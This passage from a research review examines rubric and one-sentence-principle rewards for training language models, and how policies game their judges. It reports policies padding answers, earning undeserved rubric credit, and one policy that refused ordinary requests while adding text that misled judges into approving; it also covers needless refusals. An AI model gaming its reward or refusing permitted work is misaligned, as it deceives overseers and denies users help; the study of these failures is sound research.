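Judges lost between 10 and 16 points when they used rubrics written from the prompt alone, with GPT-4o losing 13 on JudgeBench. With sample answers, they regained most of those points, but three of the four results were still slightly below those with no rubric. These experiments tested judging rather than training, and both models are weak by current standards.

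This seems to contradict Gunjal and colleagues, who found that rubrics made judges more accurate even when the rubric's writer had no reference answer, but the tasks were very different. Gunjal and colleagues paired a good medical answer with a copy that a model had deliberately made worse, for example by removing a safety warning, and a list of medical requirements is well suited to catching such changes. Both answers in a JudgeBench pair come from GPT-4o, and they can look equally complete when only one is correct. The judge used by Gunjal and colleagues also gave an overall rating after reading the rubric, so it could discount a poor criterion. This was not possible in the method of Shen and colleagues, which added up separate verdicts.

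One refinement method starts with criteria written from the prompt and eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, a model splits it into finer ones. The method discards near-duplicates and criteria that favour a weak model's answers over a strong model's, and stops after 15 rejections. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. Accuracy was 73.3% with sample answers from GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell to 60.3% when a small Llama model replaced Gemini.

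The filter that relies on the stronger model makes sense for mathematics but is harder to justify for values, since a more capable model's advice isn't necessarily kinder or fairer. Looking at sample answers doesn't have to cause the principle drift described earlier, as long as the samples are not the answers the judge will score.

Shen and colleagues then used refined rubrics as rewards for two small models. The resulting policies had the highest overall scores on a general benchmark, 82.8% and 71.1%. Shen and colleagues also emphasize that the reward rose by up to 160% during training, compared with 10–20% for simpler rubrics. This comparison is much less informative than the benchmark scores, because each policy's reward came from its own rubrics, and some rubrics leave more room for improvement than others.

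Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, show that a list of criteria, or rubric, can raise or lower a judge's accuracy depending on its quality. They trained two 8-billion-parameter judges and tested them on pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. For each pair, the untrained version of the judge wrote five rubrics, and GPT-5 graded them. With no rubric, the two judges chose correctly 50.3% and 61.0% of the time. A rubric picked at random changed this by only one or two percentage points. Rubrics with high grades raised accuracy to 58.5% and 74.7%, and rubrics with low grades cut it to 39.6% and 49.3%.

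GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the right answer from the wrong one. Knowing which answer is right makes it much easier to identify a good rubric, so a developer choosing rubrics in advance should expect a smaller benefit. Poor rubrics are still a concern because they may lead a judge away from an answer it would have preferred on its own. Kawabata and Sugawara therefore trained a judge to label each rubric as helpful or misleading and to ignore the misleading ones. As the share of poor rubrics rose from 10% to 90%, this judge's accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, while an ordinary judge's fell from 73% to 52%.

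Criteria written by people can be unhelpful too. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) reports that checklists do not always improve a model's evaluations, and that the unhelpful items often resemble ones that people wrote.

### How short can a list be?

A longer list is not always a more accurate one, and the theory of Shen and colleagues helps explain why. They treat each criterion as a vote for one of two answers. Let μ be the vector of the criteria's edges, meaning how strongly each vote leans towards the better answer on average. Let Σ describe the size of the votes' errors and how far they move together, and let w be the weights. If every edge is positive, the chance of a wrong verdict is at most exp(−Ξ/2), where

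Ξ = (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw)

Now suppose that m criteria have equal weights, the same edge μ, the same error variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between any two errors. The formula becomes

Ξ = (μ²/σ²) · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent, going from 5 criteria to 20 makes Ξ four times as large. If ρ is 0.5, the last factor rises only from 1.67 to 1.90 and can never exceed 2. Fifteen more criteria that reward thoroughness in slightly different words therefore add very little. A criterion that tends to favour the worse answer is more harmful, because it reduces the numerator and adds noise to the denominator.

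Experiments on rubric length suggest the same thing. When Gunjal and colleagues kept only the essential criteria, the policy scored 34.9% on HealthBench, compared with 37.2% for the full list. Removing the pitfall criteria made no difference, and removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. The wider range of criteria seems to have helped a little, but weighting them by importance doesn't seem to have helped. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) describes a system that gives a model a small bonus for the shortest rubric that still picks the answer people preferred. The bonus applies only when the successful rubrics average at least five items, so that the model doesn't learn to write nearly empty rubrics.

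A constitution can also be shortened. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 58 principles from Anthropic. They had a model choose between two answers in each of 300 conversations, using one principle at a time. Two principles that always lead to the same choice are redundant, so they mapped the correlations between principles and kept 15 that were distinct and fitted reliably into a cluster.

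They then trained one model on labels from all 58 principles and another on labels from the 15. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The researchers trained directly on preference pairs, so no judge scored new answers during training:

| Test | Before training | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
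| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Resistance to misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Removing three-quarters of the principles barely hurt performance, and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training) clearly improved. But the researchers didn't train a model on 15 randomly chosen principles, so these results may be due more to redundancy in the original list than to the selection method.

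In a second, less encouraging test, a judge compared the trained models' answers with the original model's on each of the 58 principles. On average, the trained models won only about 46% of the comparisons. They did well on principles such as avoiding aggression or medical advice, but won just 24–25% on "Humanity First", even though it was among the 15. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models learn clear rules about what to avoid more easily than abstract aims. The judge was itself a small model, so the way it applied "Humanity First" may also have affected the result. Either way, the models' good scores on safety benchmarks did not carry over to this judge's assessments of "Humanity First".

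### Writing the criteria before scoring

A model can turn a general text into criteria before the policy answers anything, so a developer doesn't have to choose between a short principle and a handwritten list.

Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, apply the idea to one prompt at a time. GPT-5 reads only the prompt and writes a weighted rubric. Another model writes small programs to check exact requirements, such as a word limit. Both stay fixed throughout training. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, worth 1, 0.5 or 0. It also gives the whole answer an overall score from 0 to 10, without the rubric. When a prompt has no exact requirements to check, the reward is

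R = (s_r + α s_g) / (1 + α)

where s_r is the weighted rubric score, s_g is the overall score divided by 10, and α sets the influence of the overall score.

The driving question shows what such a system could do with "do what's best for humanity". Suppose the daughter mentions in passing that her father started taking sleeping pills last month. A model asked to apply the principle to her question might write these criteria:

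1. The answer recommends a formal assessment of his driving (weight 1.0).
2. It explains when he should stop driving at once (1.0).
3. It suggests a respectful way to raise the subject (0.7).
4. It names another way for him to get about (0.7).
5. It acknowledges how hard this is for the daughter (0.3).

The weights add up to 3.7. Three invented answers, with α set to 1, might score as follows:

| Answer | Criteria met | Rubric score | Overall score | Combined reward |
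|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound general advice | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| A kind letter with little advice | 3, 5 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Advice to ask his doctor about the pills today, and to talk him out of driving until then | 2, 3 | 0.46 | 0.9 | 0.68 |

The first two answers get the same overall score, but the first scores higher on the rubric, and anyone can see why. People can also dispute the rubric before training starts. They might object that it gives a respectful conversation less weight than a driving test, or that it leaves out the other people on the road.

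The third answer gives the most useful advice but earns less than half marks on the list, because the writer of the rubric overlooked the pills. The overall score brings it almost level with the first answer. Weng and colleagues reduce α steadily during training because they expect a general impression to be most useful early on, so this correction would fade in their system. They did not test other schedules.

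With the rubric, the writer of the criteria has to interpret "best for humanity" instead of the judge, and that writer is often a similar model. Large sets of criteria are also less open to inspection than a short constitution, which loses much of the constitution's appeal. The medical data of Gunjal and colleagues contain about 155,000 criteria, and no one will check them all.

Weng and colleagues also compared the parts of their reward. They ranked answers with each version on a standard benchmark, then used each to train a 7-billion-parameter model, keeping everything else the same:

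| Reward | Accuracy in ranking answers | Following exact instructions, after training | Writing, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Overall score | 80.0 | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 77.0 | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 84.7 | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and programs | 85.1 | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The rubric ranked answers less accurately than the overall score, as Shen and colleagues found for lists written from the prompt alone, but the loss here was only three points. As a training reward, it did as well as the overall score for instructions and much better for writing. A judge's accuracy on a benchmark is therefore an imperfect guide to its value in training. This may be because the benchmark includes many questions of fact, where the rubric did especially badly, while the writing test measures how well an answer meets the requirements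 of a particular task. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone. However, the overall score measured general quality, so nobody yet knows whether a terse principle would work as well in its place.

### One list for every prompt

A fixed list is easier to inspect. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025), in *QA-LIGN*, had strong models expand three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) into 167 questions and used the same questions for every prompt, skipping irrelevant ones. Of these, 42 are yes-or-no questions and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. The questions belong to 40 groups. A group scores −1 if the answer fails any of its yes-or-no questions, and otherwise takes the lowest of its grades. The average of the groups under a principle gives that principle's score, and the basic reward is

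r = min(s_harmless, (s_helpful + s_honest + s_harmless) / 3)

An answer that scores 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.8 for honesty and 0.2 for harmlessness receives a reward of 0.2, its lowest score, rather than the average of 0.6. Helpfulness therefore can't make up for harm. Under the single principle "do what's best for humanity", the judge decides how to weigh the two.

Dineen and colleagues used this reward in GRPO to train a Llama model previously altered to answer harmful requests. The policy wrote a draft, criticized it and revised it, and the judge scored both versions. After 100 training steps, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time across six safety tests, compared with 41.9% and 42.8% for policies trained the same way with each of two leading preference models. The difference was smaller on a second group of attacks, which succeeded 50.9% of the time, compared with 54.5% and 55.1%. Accuracy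 in mathematics and reasoning did not fall.

This method uses written principles directly as a reward, but the comparison doesn't show whether dividing the three principles into 167 questions helped. The rival preference models had learned from general comparisons of answers, and no policy learned from a judge that saw the three principles undivided. The questions alone also didn't prevent needless refusals. A version without the draft and revision refused 23% of harmless requests, while the full method refused fewer than 1%. Policies that revised their drafts under the rival preference models also rarely refused, so the revision step probably prevented the refusals.

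Scoring each criterion separately also requires many more calls to the judge. By the paper's formula, one update with 16 prompts, 5 answers to each and 167 criteria takes 16 × 5 × 167 = 13,360 calls, compared with 80 for a single overall score.

### A constitution in 329 items

*From Constitutions to Control* describes the most detailed conversion of a constitution into criteria, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 turned Claude's constitution into 329 items. Each item describes one behaviour, and a higher score always means more of it, so excessive harshness and excessive softness in feedback are separate items. For some items, the judge has to compare two answers. To detect flattery, for example, it checks whether the model's assessment changes when the user's stated opinion is removed from the prompt.

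The experiments used 89 of the items. The researchers put the constitution in the prompt of the model they were going to train, had it rank sets of answers, and fitted the item weights that best reproduced its rankings. With Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on flattery was positive, even though the constitution discourages flattery. A developer using Gemma's overall judgments as a reward would have encouraged flattery without knowing. Because the weight was visible, the researchers could change it to a penalty. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it, and this effect extended to kinds of text that were not in the training data.

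The rubric can also keep a policy from learning a bias that the rubric's items cannot express. The researchers altered preference labels to increasingly favour stereotyped job recommendations for men and women. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric has an item for treating people differently, but none for which sex benefits, so the weights could not easily encode a preference for the stereotype.

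Other gaps are less welcome. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey that strongly favours rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely misses some possible true reward. The survey uses the proof to argue against single scores, but it applies at least as directly to rubrics, whose criteria are usually combined into a single score anyway. The paper on the 329 items also warns that training may push a model towards behaviour that no item covers. Its experiments did little to test this risk, because they trained on the best-scoring answer to each prompt from a fixed set. In reinforcement learning, which they did not use, the policy would keep writing new answers and could discover what the list leaves out.

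## How do models game a judge, and what reduces it?

Researchers measure how much a policy games its judge by training it against one scorer and grading its answers with a better one not used in training.

### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used the labels to train other preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to supply the proxy reward. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score for the policy's answers followed this curve:

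R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, and R is the improvement in the large model's score. α describes how much the policy gains from moving, and β describes how quickly that gain shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero shows that R peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). R falls back to zero when d is e (about 2.7) times that value.

For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.4, quality peaks at a KL divergence of about 20, with a gain of 1.8, and returns to its starting level at a divergence of about 148. Lowering β to 0.3 moves the peak to about 106 and raises the gain to 3.1. In the experiments, α hardly depended on the size of the preference model, so larger models helped mainly by lowering β. More labels also helped, but preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

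A KL penalty had much the same effect as ending training sooner. The policy stopped earlier on the curve, but the curve itself did not improve. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in quality. If the proxy score were true quality plus such noise, higher-scoring answers would still be better on average, though by less than the difference in scores. For quality to fall, the errors must follow some other pattern, such as being largest for the unusual answers the policy learns to write.

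*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends these results to methods that train directly on preference pairs, with no separate preference model, and reports that the same formula fits. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one for a simplified model in which the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average gain in true quality can't exceed

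σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise the ceiling and only adds risk. Data raises it slowly. With p at 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by about a third. Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges fitted the predicted pattern closely, though they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers and did not use reinforcement learning.

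A judge prompted with "do what's best for humanity" hasn't learned from a set of M comparisons, so this formula gives no safe distance for it. A developer would have to look for the peak by grading checkpoints some other way.

### When the judge credits what is not there

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to rubrics. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). Three outside judges from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference in the scores came from the judges.

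Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They measured what share of these, by weight, all three outside judges rejected:

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with outside judges before training | New credit that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
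| gpt-oss-120b | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in training with the weak judge, the policy mostly learned how to earn credit it didn't deserve. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise on the medical questions. On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

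The figures for the strong judge, gpt-oss-120b, are harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and scientific experts, it did about as well as the three outside judges. Some of the credit that the outside judges rejected may therefore reflect ordinary disagreement about borderline answers.

A model sorted 53,447 cases in which a judge had given undeserved credit. In 36%, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several parts. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to recommend a driving assessment and explain what it involves, the judge might accept the recommendation alone. In 35%, the judge treated something the answer only implied as if the answer had stated it. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes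 as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers became under the same policy when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the outside judges' scores, while the training judge's scores were still rising. A developer could try this with a sentence in place of the rubric, but the test relies on the prompt making a large difference. The medical rubrics raised the untrained model's score from 0.25 to 0.75, but one sentence about humanity might change its answers very little.

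### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Better judging did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge with the model it had started from. When the outside judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. When they judged the answers without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

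| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. The policy met more of the criteria that reward including something and slightly fewer of the others. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that the link between the rubrics' imbalance and these changes is a correlation, since they didn't train on a more balanced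 rubric. They also ran each configuration only once.

The 78.4% depends on how the judges were told to compare answers. Their instructions said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer, which came close to describing the trained policy's faults. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later tested one of its own policies under the same instructions and under another study's. The policy beat its starting model in only 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. The paper did not report this check for a policy trained in the standard way, so we don't know how much of the preference for the untrained model would remain under different instructions. The rise in false claims is firmer evidence of harm because it came from a separate count.

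### Which failure should a single sentence make more likely?

None of these experiments used a one-sentence principle, so what follows is an inference. A principle such as "do what's best for humanity" should make undeserved credit more likely than a rubric does, because the judge has to form an overall impression instead of finding a particular item in the answer. An answer can create a good impression by sounding caring or mentioning the welfare of others. Giving credit for that would resemble the mistake of accepting the right topic in place of a specific claim.

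In theory, omission should be less of a problem with a one-sentence principle than with a rubric. The sentence covers everything that matters to humanity, including truth and brevity, so a judge that notices padding or a false claim can mark the answer down. But if the judge never checks the facts, the effect on the policy is the same as if a rubric had left them out. Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of rubrics as overfitting to one fixed guess about the right criteria. With a terse principle, the policy would instead overfit to how the judge tends to interpret the principle.

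Such a failure would also be harder to detect. Three outside judges can check whether an answer recommends a driving assessment. But if they give an answer a 5 for serving humanity and the training judge gives it an 8, the policy may have fooled the training judge, or the judges may interpret the principle differently. Mahmoud and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases without a list of criteria.

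### Judges that reason before scoring

If the judge is the weak point, an obvious remedy is to have it reason before it scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, compared judges that reason in writing with judges that give a score at once. They treated gpt-oss-120b's scores as correct and trained smaller judges to imitate them. The scores ran from 0 to 9 and followed general rules about helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and following instructions. Like a terse principle, these rules apply to every prompt, though they are longer. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training three policies.

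All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges eventually gamed them. Their scores from the training judge approached the maximum of 9 while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Increasing the judge's size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters generally delayed the fall and raised the peak gpt-oss-120b score, but didn't prevent the fall. Neither did adding a KL penalty or giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt.

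Policies trained with reasoning judges kept improving by gpt-oss-120b's scores, even though those judges did not agree with it better on ordinary answers. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9, slightly below the 87.8 of the largest non-reasoning judge. As in the experiments of Weng and colleagues, a test on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted how useful a judge was in training. Policies did best with a judge that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each score, and those trained with a judge that wrote about 40 gamed it more severely.

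But the high scores did not reflect quality. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 answers from the most successful policy, and in every one it declined an ordinary request and added text that misled the judge into approving. Its scores had risen slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly, presumably once it had learned to do this. Adding warnings to the judge's instructions did not stop gpt-oss-120b from approving these answers.

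The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On a public creative-writing benchmark scored by GPT-4.1, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, ahead of the much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two policies scored lower. Refusals had already raised an automatic harmlessness score in the "best for humanity" run, but here they raised a score for general quality.

The reasoning judges worked this well only if they were first trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, so they may have learned its blind spots too. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled. Newer judges may be harder to fool in this way, but even when a training judge and an outside judge agree that answers are good, someone still has to read the answers to check.

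### Better arguments without better judgment

A judge can also apply its standard competently and still train the wrong behavior. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Google model, Gemma 4 4B, for arguing well about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better judgments. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic solver to check that no course of action could satisfy both conflicting duties.

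For each dilemma, the policy wrote eight arguments based on an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders. It considered 15 aspects of argument quality, but only its overall preference counted towards the reward. When tested on arguments written by people, the model agreed with human raters in 78.5% of the cases where it gave the same verdict in both orders.

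They tested the trained policy on three outside benchmarks:

| Share of cases in which the model... | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
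| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The policy had become more decisive, but it was no better at questioning what users told it and slightly worse at interpreting fables. It also used "must" and "should" far more often, and "because" and "though" less. Of the stylistic features the researchers tracked, the reward favoured words like "must" and "should" the most.

The general standard here omitted something important, because a judge of argument quality may not mark down a clear, well-organized and persuasive argument for starting from a false premise. "Do what's best for humanity" is broader, but a judge applying it could easily reward the same confident tone. The changes for the worse are small, and the researchers trained each version of the model only once, but all three versions showed the same contrast between consistency and judgment. None of them used a separate,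 fixed judge, so the effect could partly come from the model judging itself.

In the same experiment, the researchers used a common safeguard, penalizing answers that were long compared with the others in their group. The answers still grew from 780 words to 1,078, because this penalty has no effect when all the answers grow together. With GRPO, a length limit has to be based on something outside the group.

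### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcut at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore leaves out a random part of each rubric at each step. It scores all the answers in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

To see why this might help, suppose one answer beats its group's average only because it meets a single criterion with a weight of 1. Another has the same lead from ten criteria with weights of 0.1 each. If the developer drops each criterion with probability f, the average lead shrinks by the same factor for both answers, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels that factor. The variance of the lead is

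f(1 − f) Σ w_k² δ_k²

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and δ_k is how far the answer's result on it differs from the group's average. With f at 0.5 and every δ_k set to 1 for simplicity, the variance is 0.25 for the first answer and 0.025 for the second. The signal for an answer that depends on one trick is much noisier, which should slow down learning the trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established explanation.

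They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them on other benchmarks. These are the outside judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

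Dropout hardly changed the peak on the medical questions, but in both subjects it reduced the later decline without stopping it. On the science questions, the policy trained without dropout was ten points better at its peak than the policy trained with dropout was later in training. A developer who can grade checkpoints with a stronger judge would therefore gain more from stopping at the right time than from dropout. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, as did a rival method that puts more weight on the criteria that best separate the current answers.

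Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raises this to 50%, and it further improved the outside judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

The method drops criteria but always keeps at least three, so it can't be applied to a single-sentence principle. The nearest equivalent would be to pick one of several principles at random for each group of answers, similar to how Bai and colleagues picked one for each pair. The result for near-duplicates suggests that these principles would need to differ in substance, because a shortcut that satisfied one rewording of "do what's best for humanity" would probably satisfy the others.

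### Rewarding precision

Ryu and colleagues dealt with padding more directly. An ordinary rubric reward measures recall, or how much of the desired content an answer includes. They added precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are necessary and factually correct.

To decide which sentences are necessary, a judge matches them to the rubric. Each criterion has one point of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. If five sentences all recommend a driving assessment, each gets only a fifth of a point. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold that the judge sets for the answer. The reward combines precision P and recall R:

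r = (1 + β²) P R / (β² P + R)

In this formula, β sets the importance of recall relative to precision and is unrelated to the KL penalty. When β is 1, a rambling answer with a recall of 0.8 and a precision of 0.25 scores 0.38, while a tighter answer with 0.7 on both scores 0.7. A reward based on recall alone would have scored the rambling answer higher.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with this reward and several alternatives. GPT-5.4 then compared the results with the starting model's answers, without a rubric:

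| Reward | Recall | Precision | Wins against starting model | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Recall, with two general criteria added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| One overall comparison with the starting model's answer | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Recall and precision, judging each sentence's necessity directly | 33.8% | 47.7% | 44.0% | 4,312 |
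| Recall and precision, with shared credit | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The best of the other rubric methods, which adds new criteria during training, won 10.6% of comparisons. On HealthBench, the precision reward won 74.1%, compared with 22.1% for that method and 7.1% for recall alone.

The two general criteria in the second row are each one sentence long. One requires every part of the answer to be needed, and the other requires every claim to be correct. Adding them to the rubric hardly helped, perhaps because they carried too little weight among the other criteria, or because nearly every long answer failed them, so they didn't distinguish between answers. The win rate rose to 44% when a judge applied the same two ideas to each sentence of the answer and precision counted as much as recall. A broad standard may therefore work better when the judge applies it to small pieces of an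 answer.

Of these rewards, the overall comparison in the third row is the closest to a judge with a single sentence. The judge compared the new answer with one from the starting model, considering coverage, necessity and correctness together, and picked the better one. Training with this reward gave a win rate almost as high as the full method's, though the answers covered less of the rubric. The win rate is somewhat inflated because answers were compared with the starting model's in both training and testing. Still, this is the best sign so far that a general judgment can resist padding if the judge compares answers and is told what to avoid.

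The full precision reward needs a rubric, because a judge can only tell whether a sentence is necessary by checking it against a list of required content. Given only "do what's best for humanity", a judge could still check whether each sentence is true and useful. But rewarding precision alone would favour an answer of one safe, true sentence, so training would also have to reward completeness.

### Refitting the reward during training

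Another approach is to change the reward as the policy changes. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) started with 4,000 example answers written by GPT-5.1 for adults or children. They described every answer by eight features, including its length and a judge's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple statistical model learned to tell the example answers from the policy's own, and an answer earned more reward the more it looked like an example.

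If this reward stays fixed, the policy can push a rewarded trait beyond its level in the examples. In one experiment, the statistical model had learned that longer answers looked more like the examples. With the reward frozen, the average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the examples averaged 532. By the end, the frozen reward usually ranked the policy's answers above the examples they were supposed to imitate. When the researchers refitted the statistical model to the policy's recent answers throughout training, great length no longer counted as a sign of a good answer, and the average stayed near 648 tokens.

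The policy trained with the refitted reward beat the original model in 85.8% of decided comparisons, against 58.1% with the frozen reward. Both policies started from supervised training on the examples, which alone reached 79.0%. Removing length from the list of features gave nearly the same benefit as refitting, with the frozen reward then reaching 83.7% and the refitted one 84.6%. Refitting is therefore most useful against shortcuts that nobody has thought to remove.

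Wiliński and colleagues also tried the simplest alternative, rewarding the average of the judge's helpfulness and harmlessness scores. After the same supervised training, this lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%. On a different model, Gemma 3 4B, the simple reward did better than the refitted one, 75.9% to 61.8%, so neither is always better. A single language model judged all these comparisons.

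A developer could add a judge's score for "do what's best for humanity" to the list of features. The policy would then learn to match the scores that the example answers typically receive, instead of maximizing its own score. That would remove much of the incentive to game the judge, but the examples would determine what counts as good, and the sentence would only help to describe them. A developer with only the sentence couldn't use this method, because the reward is refit against the examples.

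## Do more demanding ideals make training less stable?

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether more demanding ideals make training less stable. A direct test would compare otherwise identical policies trained on single sentences that differ only in how demanding they are. Training on "be a saint" might be expected to go wrong more often than training on "be decent", because it sets a higher standard. *A list of research directions in character training*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still treats it as an open question which differences between constitutions matter most.

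A demanding ideal could cause trouble in four ways, and each predicts a different kind of instability:

| Property of the ideal | Predicted trouble |
|---|---|
| Few of the policy's answers qualify | Updates vanish or depend on one or two answers, so learning stalls or becomes noisy |
| No answer is ever good enough | Over-optimization, because the policy keeps chasing higher scores after the judge can no longer tell which answers are better |
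| The target lies far from the starting policy | Over-optimization on unfamiliar answers, and large differences between runs, because some find the target by luck and others don't |
| The ideal conflicts with helpfulness | A drift, sometimes a sudden one, towards refusing or saying very little |

An ideal can have one of these properties without the others. Few answers satisfy the earlier rule about quoting a book letter for letter, but a perfect answer exists. No answer is funny enough to fully satisfy "the funnier the better", but almost any policy can make some progress on it.

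### Raising the price of a mistake

The closest thing to a direct test varies a numerical penalty instead of a one-sentence principle. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth. The reward was 1 for a correct solution, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong solution. A model that maximizes this reward should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds λ / (1 + λ), which is 50% for λ = 1, 91% for λ = 10 and 95% for λ = 20. The training settings were the same for every penalty above zero.

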